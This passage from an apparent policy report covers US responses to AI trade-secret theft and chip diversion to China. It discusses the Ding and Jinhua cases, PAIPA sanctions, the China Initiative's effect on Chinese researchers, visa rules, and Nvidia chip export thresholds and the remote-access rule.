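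In plea bargains, prosecutors and the defence can agree on the loss. The defence's *Sentencing Memorandum* (2025) for Liming Li, another defendant in California, gives an agreed figure of $206,582.29.

| Defendant | Convicted of | What the case concerned | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaolang Zhang | Theft, one count (guilty plea) | Apple's self-driving car project; Zhang was leaving for a Chinese carmaker | 120 days |
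| Linwei Ding | Theft, seven counts (jury) | Google's AI supercomputers | One year less a day |
| Anthony Levandowski | Theft, one count (guilty plea) | Google's self-driving car project; Levandowski's new company went to Uber | 18 months; pardoned before serving it |
| Xiaoqing Zheng | Conspiracy to commit economic espionage (jury) | General Electric's turbines | Two years |
| Chenguang Gong | Theft, one count (guilty plea) | Sensors that detect missile launches | 46 months |
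| Xiaorong You | Economic espionage and theft (jury) | Linings for drink cans | 14 years; an appeals court ordered a new sentencing |
| Yanjun Xu | Conspiracy and attempt to commit economic espionage and theft (jury) | Aircraft engines; Xu was a Chinese intelligence officer | 20 years; released in a prisoner exchange |

The number of counts explains little about the length of a sentence. Gong had one count and Ding had seven, yet Gong's sentence was almost four times as long. Gong's case involved technology that the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced* says was developed for the US government. Zheng received only two years despite an espionage conviction. You's fourteen-year sentence rested partly on an estimated loss of more than $100 million, and the appeals court rejected the trial judge's method of estimating that loss. These seven cases are too few and too varied to show whether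 courts treat theft for China more harshly, but they do show that prosecutors cannot guarantee a long sentence for copying AI secrets, which weakens deterrence even for engineers who live in California.

### Rivals closer to home

Much of the litigation over AI secrets does not involve China. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, sued Uber over the files Levandowski took and settled in 2018 for Uber shares worth about $245 million. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI engineers to get xAI's secrets. The same month Scale AI, which supplies training data, sued its competitor Mercor over documents a departing employee had allegedly taken.

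This is unsurprising because an engineer can change jobs within San Francisco without moving house, and the new employer has the chips to use whatever the engineer brings. A civil suit also requires less proof than a prosecution, and an American competitor has assets to pay damages, so Uber was a much better defendant for Google than Zhisuan would have been.

Theft of a method by one American laboratory from another does not shorten the American lead over China, though it may give others more places to take the method from. National-security enforcement therefore covers a small part of the theft that companies worry about. The absence of a civil suit against a Chinese laboratory is also weak evidence that no theft took place.

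### Sanctions after the acquittal

On 19 October 2026, two months after the acquittal, the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to Ding. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), which became law on 5 January 2023. The process works as follows:

1. Officials identify a foreign person or organisation that has knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets on or after that date. They may also name those who gave the theft significant support, companies that those people or organisations own or control, and the chief executives and directors of the entities they name.
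2. They find that the theft is reasonably likely to cause, or has materially contributed to, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.
3. The president reports the names to Congress.
4. For an organisation, the president must choose at least five penalties from a list of twelve, which includes frozen assets, bans on bank transfers and limits on loans. Individuals face frozen assets and a visa ban. The president can waive the penalties in the national interest.
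5. The target can ask the government to remove it from the list or challenge the decision in court, where a judge reviews the officials' reasoning with deference.

This process does not require a link to a foreign government, and no jury hears the evidence. The target may never have been charged with a crime.

The United States did not use PAIPA until February 2026, and that case was unrelated to China. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) lists the targets as Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian, Zelenyuk's company Operation Zero, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. Operation Zero deals in exploits, tools for breaking into computers through software flaws. Peter Williams, a former executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, had already pleaded guilty to two counts of theft in connected proceedings, according to Arab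 News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026). The case fitted the law well because a foreign company had bought hacking tools stolen from a defence contractor.

The October case fits PAIPA less clearly. The five entities are Zhisuan, the investment company behind MiraclePlus, and three of that company's partnerships. The State Department found that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft. But more than half of the 105 documents at issue left Google in the summer of 2022, before PAIPA took effect, and Ding had finished the main uploads before he founded Zhisuan. The December 2023 download does fall within the period PAIPA covers, and Ding's knowledge can be attributed to the company he founded.

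Whether Zhisuan benefited from the theft is also debatable. It received seed money because Ding advertised his experience at Google, which an engineer may lawfully do. Officials can respond that Ding offered to replicate Google's platform and kept thousands of pages that would have helped him do it. The State Department could act on its own finding that the theft and the benefit were connected, without having to prove it in court as a prosecutor would.

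The finding of a significant threat is even harder to reconcile with the trial. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Both conclusions can be right if officials were considering what a more capable company could do with the files, but there is no public evidence that any company received them.

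The practical target of the sanctions was probably MiraclePlus. Zhisuan had at most three employees besides its founder, and Ding had been unable to travel since the FBI took his passport in January 2024. MiraclePlus backs two classes of start-ups a year under Lu Qi, a former senior Microsoft executive. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that administers sanctions, lists five penalties for two of MiraclePlus's funds: a freeze on their American assets, restrictions on loans from American banks, bans on foreign-exchange and banking transactions within US jurisdiction, and a ban on significant investments in the funds by Americans.

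Prosecutors had presented MiraclePlus as deceived by Ding, at least about the reference, and it agreed to invest only after he had finished the main uploads. Neither point protects it, because PAIPA's wording on supporters does not separately require that they knew of the theft. The effect on Chinese start-ups is likely to be moderate. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* explains that blocking normally extends to companies at least 50% owned by blocked owners, but MiraclePlus usually takes 7%. Other Chinese investors may still ask more questions before backing an engineer who promises to copy an American employer's systems.

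### What happened to Fujian Jinhua

In an earlier case, the government's prosecution failed but its restriction succeeded. Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company, was building a factory for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, with help from the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC. The American memory maker Micron accused UMC of hiring away its engineers in Taiwan and using its secrets to design the chips.

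On 29 October 2018 the Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List. It said Jinhua's new factory threatened the long-term survival of American suppliers to the military and probably relied on technology of American origin. Three days later the Justice Department launched the China Initiative and announced that it had charged Jinhua, UMC and three individuals with conspiring to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets.

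Almost immediately after the listing, UMC suspended its work for Jinhua and American equipment makers withdrew their engineers. Jinhua did not start the mass production it had planned. UMC pleaded guilty to a theft charge in 2020 and paid $60 million. Jinhua went to trial, and in February 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted it because prosecutors had not proved that it obtained and misused Micron's secrets, but the company remained on the Entity List.

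The listing stopped Jinhua's project, which a conviction more than five years later could not have done. But it did not establish that Jinhua was guilty, and the company lost its business before it could defend itself. Supporters can point to UMC's guilty plea as good evidence that the technology was stolen, even if Jinhua's own role remained unproved. They can also argue that Commerce was judging a future risk, not punishing a past crime. That argument is legally sound, but it would also justify listing a Chinese competitor that had stolen nothing.

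Stopping Jinhua also did not stop China from making memory chips. ChangXin Memory Technologies, which built partly on patents and documents from the bankrupt German company Qimonda, became the country's leading DRAM maker instead.

Jinhua was vulnerable because a memory factory needs American machines and the engineers who maintain them. Without that dependence, a charge against a Chinese company can have little effect for years. Prosecutors accused Pangang, a Chinese steel group, of economic espionage over DuPont's process for making white pigment, then spent years disputing whether they had properly served the company with a summons and whether it had sovereign immunity. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that the department dropped the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the charges again. A software start-up like Zhisuan needs American suppliers less than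 Jinhua did. A Chinese AI laboratory falls somewhere in between, because it can write its own software but still wants Nvidia's chips.

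## The China Initiative and the movement of AI researchers

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the Justice Department's China Initiative in November 2018, along with the charges against Jinhua, and it ran until February 2022. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022), an editorial by the editor of the Science journals, reports that Sessions declared "enough is enough" and warned of threats to universities and research institutions as well as to defence and intelligence targets. Because the department treated universities as targets of Chinese espionage, its prosecutors began to look closely at professors.

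### What prosecutors charged

The department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so outsiders had to compile their own lists. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review published a database of 77 cases and more than 150 defendants, drawn from court records and the department's web pages. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Another 23 concerned research integrity, mostly allegations that academics had hidden Chinese ties from a university or a federal funding agency. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants. Of the 148 individuals charged, 130 were of Chinese heritage. Shortly after the magazine asked for comment, the department removed 39 defendants from its own list.

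The conviction rate makes the programme look worse than it was, because many cases were still pending and some defendants were hackers or executives in China who will probably never face trial. Prosecutors did badly in several of the academic cases, which are a fairer test because nearly all of those defendants lived in the United States.

In 2019 Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, became the first academic charged under the China Initiative. Prosecutors said he had concealed a post at Fuzhou University while working on federal grants. A jury convicted him on four counts in April 2022, but the trial judge threw out the three fraud counts because the agencies had received the research they paid for. In July 2024 an appeals court reversed the last conviction, for a false statement on a university form, because prosecutors had not shown that the statement could have influenced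 a funding decision.

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first to stand trial. Congress bars NASA from funding joint work with Chinese universities, and prosecutors said Hu had hidden a part-time post in Beijing to get NASA money. At the trial, an FBI agent admitted using false information to put Hu on the federal no-fly list. The jury deadlocked, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu for lack of evidence that he intended to defraud NASA.

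The arrest of Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, caused the most alarm among scientists. Prosecutors charged Chen in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later, admitting they could no longer meet their burden of proof, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice "China Initiative" Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*. By then Chen's laboratory had closed and the research group had dispersed. Chen later moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics, so the China Initiative, which was meant to protect American technology, helped take a leading engineer out of a field the United States is trying to dominate.

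Prosecutors also won some cases. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese background, of lying to investigators about the Thousand Talents Plan and hiding income he received from China. In trade-secret cases, juries convicted the drink-can chemist Xiaorong You and the intelligence officer Yanjun Xu. Supporters can fairly say the Initiative caught real thieves and spies, but most of them were not professors.

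### Why the department ended it

Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, explained the decision in a speech on 23 February 2022, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). He said the department had wanted a coherent approach to Chinese government espionage, hacking and theft, and he thought genuine security concerns had driven its actions. He did not concede that prosecutors had been biased, but he said that grouping cases under one country's name had fed a "harmful perception" that they applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also accepted that the grant cases could frighten scientists and so damage American research.

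The department replaced the Initiative with a Strategy for Countering Nation-State Threats, which also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea. The more important change for academic cases was that Olsen's division would now supervise them from Washington. It would consider whether the researcher meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered, and whether the case had any connection to national or economic security. Voluntarily correcting a form would count against prosecution. Prosecutors would have struggled to meet these conditions in the cases against Hu and Tao.

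The House passed a bill in 2024 to revive the China Initiative, but it lapsed without a Senate vote. House appropriators tried again in 2025 through the Justice Department's budget, but the spending law of January 2026 left their instruction out. Prosecutors lost little without the Initiative, since they were still able to charge Linwei Ding two years after it ended.

### Did scientists leave?

The best-known study of the Initiative's effects is *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), published in the journal PNAS in 2023. It tracked scientists with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later from one abroad. According to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford centre on China's economy, the number leaving each year rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. Departures increased by 75% after the Initiative began. The share going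 to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67% over the whole period.

These figures show that more scientists left, but they are weak evidence about why. Returns to China had been climbing for years, and by 2018 were already four to five times their 2005–2010 level among junior scientists and three to four times among experienced ones, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. Chinese universities were offering more money and better laboratories throughout this period. The timing of the moves is also uncertain, because a scientist's new address appears only in their next paper, perhaps a year or more later.

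The pandemic could have raised or lowered the number of departures. China's closed borders and scarce flights made it harder to move there, while hostility towards Asians in the United States gave people a reason to leave. A stronger study would compare Chinese scientists in the United States with those in Britain or Canada, who had similar offers from China but did not face the Initiative.

Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. The survey went out on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group formed in response to Chen's case. Worried researchers were probably more likely to answer it, and Xie and colleagues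 warn that this would exaggerate the Initiative's effect.

Of the respondents who felt unsafe, about two-thirds cited government investigations, but nearly as many cited anti-Asian hate and violence. Among the 445 who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. That fear follows directly from the grant-disclosure cases rather than from the pandemic.

### What happened to research

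Like the Justice Department, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) investigated scientists. In August 2018 the NIH, the main American funder of medical research, asked universities to look for undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 its inquiries had covered at least 214 scientists, and about 90% of the cases involved China. Some scientists lost their grants or jobs without facing any charge.

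To measure the effect on life scientists, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared 35,140 who had worked with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. Their method, called difference-in-differences, takes

effect = (change for scientists with Chinese co-authors) − (change for the others)

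Citations fell in both groups, because recent papers have had less time to be cited. On a logarithmic scale, the fall was 0.96 for scientists with Chinese co-authors and 0.87 for the others. The difference of 0.09 is a relative loss of about 9%, or about 10% after adjusting for earlier productivity and ethnicity. The number of medical and life-science papers fell by only 2%.

The subtraction removes the effects of anything that hit both groups equally, including most of the pandemic's disruption. It does not remove the effect of China's long border closure, which must have hurt scientists with Chinese collaborators more. But the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depend heavily on NIH money. Both facts suggest that the investigations caused part of the gap. Jia and colleagues cannot tell whether the affected scientists did less important work or others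 became less willing to cite it.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison across all the sciences and engineering. It matches 6,926 scientists who had Chinese co-authors with 13,685 who had other foreign co-authors. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 92% of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95% of the second. Those who stopped came disproportionately from fields such as engineering and computing, which are closer to AI than medicine is.

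Agencies may have turned these scientists down more often, or the scientists may have stopped applying, as many in the survey said they wanted to. Many also switched research subjects. Those who did lost no significant amount of federal funding relative to the comparison group, but switching did not help in the most sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware.

*Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) reports that co-publication between China and the United States began falling in 2019, and that it fell more than co-publication between China and the European Union. European scientists faced the same Chinese border closure, so politics on one side or both probably caused the larger decline with the United States. *Pandora's Box* recounts that Monica Bertagnolli, then the NIH director, later acknowledged that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian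 researchers.

Some figures cited as evidence of harm are unconvincing. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) finds that about half of 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States had entered American academia since 2018, and treats this as a sign that tensions drove out older colleagues. But the number of these professors had been growing by about 10% a year, and growth at that rate brings in many new professors even if nobody leaves. The figure also shows that American universities kept hiring Chinese computer scientists in large numbers.

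### Where AI researchers train and work

More Chinese AI researchers seem to have stayed in the United States than the wider debate suggests. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025) followed up a sample of authors from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were then working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

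Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed for the long term. In the follow-up, 87 of 100 had stayed, which is compatible with a true rate of about 79% to 92%, so there is no clear exodus. The follow-up covers the years of the Initiative, the pandemic and the new visa limits. It provides little evidence about people who were still undergraduates in Beijing in 2019.

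One of the ten who left was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. A few departures can therefore matter a great deal. More recently, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese internet company Tencent, which made Yao its chief AI scientist, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

The American share of top researchers has nevertheless fallen quickly:

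| Year and study | Working in the United States | Working in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, NeurIPS authors | 59% | 11% |
| 2022, NeurIPS authors | 42% | 28% |
| 2022, Carnegie China | 46.4% | 27.1% |
| 2025, Carnegie China | 34.2% | 40.6% |

The first two rows come from Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment in Washington. The last two come from a September 2026 study by Carnegie's China centre, as reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The two sources disagree slightly about 2022, so each pair of rows is safer to read separately than as one series. Peking and Tsinghua universities top the new ranking of where elite researchers work, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026).

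The American share of AI researchers can fall even if most Chinese researchers already in America stay, because a growing number of new ones may never come. The Information reports that Chinese researchers have increasingly chosen to stay in China to work. Restrictions may have discouraged some of them from leaving, but China also has far more good laboratories than it had in 2019. Counts of published authors also understate American strength at the frontier, because frontier companies publish little of their best work.

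DeepSeek's staff are an example of this domestic training. Johnston and Zegart's 2025 study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that only 24% of the researchers credited on DeepSeek papers had American ties, and that 63% of those had spent just one year in the United States. In June 2026 they extended the study for the Hoover Institution to 356 researchers credited on seven papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Only ten of the 31 people credited on all seven papers were in that group, so experience abroad may be more common among the company's core researchers.

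The update also reports that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and it describes retention as an American problem. A sample of DeepSeek authors cannot establish that, because most people who write papers for a Chinese company will live in China, and the sample excludes researchers who trained in America and then joined Google. The study is much better evidence that China can build a leading laboratory mostly with people who were never subject to American visa rules.

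For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China recruits its own emigrants much more successfully than it recruits foreigners. The United States can draw on both, and its visa rules affect whether it keeps that advantage.

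### The rules on people

The deemed-export rule applies US export controls to disclosures made to foreign citizens inside the United States. If a company would need a licence to send controlled technology or source code to China, it also needs one to share it with a Chinese engineer in its US office. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt. The rule does not cover published information, ordinary university teaching, or fundamental research that scientists intend to publish.

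The deemed export rule applies only to technologies that BIS has listed, and most methods for training language models are not on the list. BIS also exempted deemed exports from the AI chip controls it introduced in 2022, although older controls still require licences for Chinese staff who work on some other semiconductor technology. An employee in Ding's position could therefore do much of the same work lawfully, and companies have to protect their secrets mainly through their own security.

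Trump signed Proclamation 10043 in May 2020, and Joe Biden kept it. It denies student and exchange visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers who have studied at, worked for or taken money from institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. It does not apply to undergraduates. The government has not published the list of institutions, so applicants may learn that theirs is on it only when a consular officer refuses them a visa. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET estimated in 2021 that the rule could block 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. One advantage is that the government need not wait for a theft, but the rule excludes people because of where they studied.

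Policy on other Chinese students has swung back and forth. In May 2025, Rubio threatened to revoke their visas, and three months later Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 of them. About 266,000 were enrolled in the 2024–25 academic year, down from 373,000 five years earlier. A doctorate takes five or six years, so students deciding where to do one have reason to worry about such reversals, even if the latest announcement is friendly.

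Most foreign researchers at companies eventually need an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment for new H-1B workers from abroad, initially for one year. The government later said that students already in the country could change to an H-1B without paying it. Google would therefore pay an extra $100,000 to hire a Chinese graduate from Tsinghua, but not to hire one who had just finished at Stanford. A frontier laboratory can easily afford that for someone it badly wants, but many universities cannot. Since 2026 the visa lottery has also favoured better-paid jobs, which should help AI companies at the expense of employers that pay less.

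### How many thefts would a restriction have to prevent?

A restriction that drives researchers away can still be worth having if it prevents enough theft. With both sides measured in years of research work, it breaks even when

thefts prevented = (L × y × f) / D

where L is the number of researchers who leave because of it each year, y is how many more years each would have worked in the United States, f is the share of the benefit that the country loses when they go, and D is how many years of work one theft saves a Chinese competitor.

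The departure figures give a rough value for L. A 75% rise to 2,621 in 2021 implies that about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, which would mean departures grew about 6.6% a year from 2010 to 2018. At that rate, about 1,800 would have left in 2021, some 800 fewer than actually did. The estimate of 800 is probably too high, since the published total of 19,955 departures from 2010 to 2021 suggests that more than 1,500 scientists a year were leaving before the Initiative took effect. Suppose the Initiative caused half of the 800, so L = 400, and that each person would have stayed ten more years.

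When a researcher leaves, the United States may lose only a fraction, f, of the benefit of their work, because Americans can still read a paper written in Shanghai. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers people who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 1980 and 2019. For those who emigrated, American patent owners account for about 70% of patent citations to the work they did before leaving and 50% of citations to their later work. If patent citations are a fair measure of benefit, f is 20/70, or about 29%. For someone who would have worked on secret methods at OpenAI, f is close to 100%.

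Thefts vary even more in how much work they save a competitor. A modest one might save six months of work by a team of 20, or ten researcher-years, while a very large one might save a year's work by a laboratory of 500.

| | Theft saves 10 researcher-years | Theft saves 500 researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Departing researchers publish their work (f = 29%) | About 114 thefts a year | Two or three a year |
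| Departing researchers would have worked in secret (f = 100%) | 400 a year | Eight a year |

For comparison, the Initiative brought 19 cases with charges under the Economic Espionage Act in about three years, roughly six a year. That figure counts thefts charged, not thefts prevented, and many others surely went undetected. Even so, the programme is very unlikely to have deterred more than a hundred modest thefts a year, though it could conceivably have deterred two or three very large ones.

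Several assumptions favor one side. The formula equates a year of work saved in China with a year lost in America, and it omits what China gains from the people who return. Shvadron and colleagues found that a destination country's share of patent citations rises from about 2% to 10% when a scientist arrives, a modest average gain that would not describe someone like Yang. But the 400 come from all fields. In 2021 more than 1,000 of those who left were life scientists, so the loss to AI was much smaller than the table implies.

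### Deterrence against talent

Nobody has measured how much theft the Initiative deterred. Ding began copying Google's files in May 2022, the same month a judge sentenced Xiaorong You to fourteen years in prison. A severe sentence in a well-publicised case was not enough to stop him, but one engineer's behaviour cannot show that deterrence fails in general, since nobody can observe the thefts it prevented.

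Even without that measurement, the grant-disclosure cases seem to have done more harm than good. They rarely alleged theft, so they could deter it only indirectly, and they account for much of the fear that researchers reported. Funding agencies can usually deal with an omission by demanding a correction or withdrawing the money. Researchers who take no files have much less to fear from trade-secret prosecutions. The Justice Department can pursue engineers like Ding vigorously without frightening many other researchers, provided it checks the technical evidence before making an arrest.

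Visa restrictions are harder to judge than prosecutions. They can stop someone from ever reaching a secret, which no prosecution does, and a consular officer may know things about a military university that an employer does not. The harm they do is also harder to see, because a student who stays at Tsinghua never appears in the figures for departures. If American retention is still around 87% and the American share of top researchers is nonetheless falling, visa rules probably matter more for AI than the prosecutions do. But relaxing them would not restore the position of 2019, because China now has better laboratories and its own travel limits may keep some researchers at home.

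## How the chip controls work and how they are enforced

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines restricted chips by measurable properties, so an exporter can usually tell from a data sheet whether a chip needs a licence for China. Nvidia has repeatedly used these definitions to design chips that fall just outside them.

### What makes a chip restricted

The main measure in the rules, total processing performance (TPP), combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

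TPP = T × b

where T is how many trillions of operations the chip can do each second and b is the length of each number in bits. AI chips typically work twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by b gives much the same score whichever length the maker advertises. A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

An exporter needs a licence to send China any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. Data-centre chips also need a licence if their TPP is at least 1,600 and their performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Nvidia's H100 is far over both limits. It performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 / 814, or about 19.4.

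The first version of the rule, from October 2022, had no density test. It covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly swap results, so officials expected slow links to make a chip much less useful for training. Nvidia kept the computing speed of its A100 and H100, cut the links to 400 gigabytes a second, and lawfully sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800.

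BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping link speed as a criterion and adding density. Without a density test, a buyer could have replaced one large restricted chip with several small ones that were just as advanced. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm ST&R, describes two other changes. Exporters had to notify BIS before selling some chips just below the limits, and the licence requirement began to depend on where a buyer has its headquarters as well as the chips' destination.

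| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule. The notification tier starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2, and the H20 is slightly below the 2,400 and 3.2 limits. It does less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second as the H100, but it reads from its memory faster. TPP does not measure memory speed, which often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model for users.

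### How the rules reach chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and many go into servers without entering the United States. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to a foreign-made chip that meets two conditions. The chip must fit a technical description, such as the TPP limits, and its maker must have produced it either directly from certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment came from such technology. Every advanced chip factory uses some American machines or software, so advanced chips almost always meet the second condition.

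The rule also has a destination test, which BIS has widened. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), BIS extended the version for advanced chips in January 2025 to match its new worldwide controls. A Malaysian company that resells an Nvidia server to a buyer in a neighbouring country can therefore need US permission. BIS applies a broader version to named companies. National Law Review reports that in October 2023 BIS put 13 Chinese organisations on the Entity List for developing advanced chips, with a marking that triggers this version. A foreign factory may then need a licence to make chips for them. In December 2024, BIS extended the approach to foreign-made chipmaking machines but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls.

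American prosecutors cannot easily arrest a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, so they rely mainly on BIS's power to cut off the American chips the reseller needs.

### Three changes of direction since 2025

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule to stop China from getting chips through third countries. The rule also controlled the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, saying the rule would burden American companies and offend the countries placed in its second tier. BIS promised a replacement, which took eighteen months.

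In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it now needed a licence for the H20, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. In July the administration relented, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Nvidia then agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. The arrangement was legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control law forbids fees for licence applications.

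Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which matches the H100's TPP but has more and faster memory. The US government would take 25% of the revenue. Supporters of the sale wanted to keep Chinese developers on American hardware while reserving the newer Blackwell chips for other buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, but Blackwell's B200 does not because its TPP is about 36,000.

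For any given chip, the total computing power Nvidia sends to China may not exceed half of what it sends to American customers. According to the Federal Register (2026), the buyer has to screen remote users, the exporter has to list any remote users in China, and an independent laboratory has to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The testing also solved the tax problem, because the government can collect its 25% as an import tariff when the chips arrive for inspection.

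By December 2026, a Chinese company could buy H200s if both governments agreed, but could not lawfully import B200s. It could rent either chip abroad until November.

### The remote-access rule

American export law controls goods, software and technology. Renting a computer does not clearly involve exporting any of them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was outside its rules. It repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese laboratory could therefore rent a cluster in Malaysia that no one could lawfully have exported to China.

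The November rule mostly avoids this problem by controlling the chips rather than their rental. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP in total across the chips serving these customers.

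That is about 758 H200s. At 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, they perform roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The chips could train Kimi K2 Thinking in about five months but would need more than fifty years for Grok 4, based on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. So the threshold allows useful research and smaller models but blocks anything like the largest American training runs.

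BIS anticipated some ways around the limit. It counts data centres together if their operator has networked them to work as a single unit. An operator that bought chips for local customers also needs a licence before turning them over to Chinese customers, even if it had no part in the original export. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt, so the limit doesn't affect much of the ordinary business of companies such as ByteDance. However, it may be hard for an outsider to tell what a rented chip is being used for.

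A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence rules.

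Chip designers and factories face tighter checks too. In 2024 investigators found that TSMC had made parts for Huawei's Ascend processors under an order from another Chinese company. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Factories have since had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, for example because BIS trusts the designer or a trusted packaging company has counted the transistors. The November rule closes some of these routes for designers BIS has not approved, depending on where the designer or its parent is based, so a start-up in Singapore may face more paperwork even for an ordinary phone chip.

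The same rule formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including the unenforced control on model parameters. The United States has thus tightened controls on the chips used to train models while dropping its specific export control on the models themselves.

### Who wrote it, and when it applies

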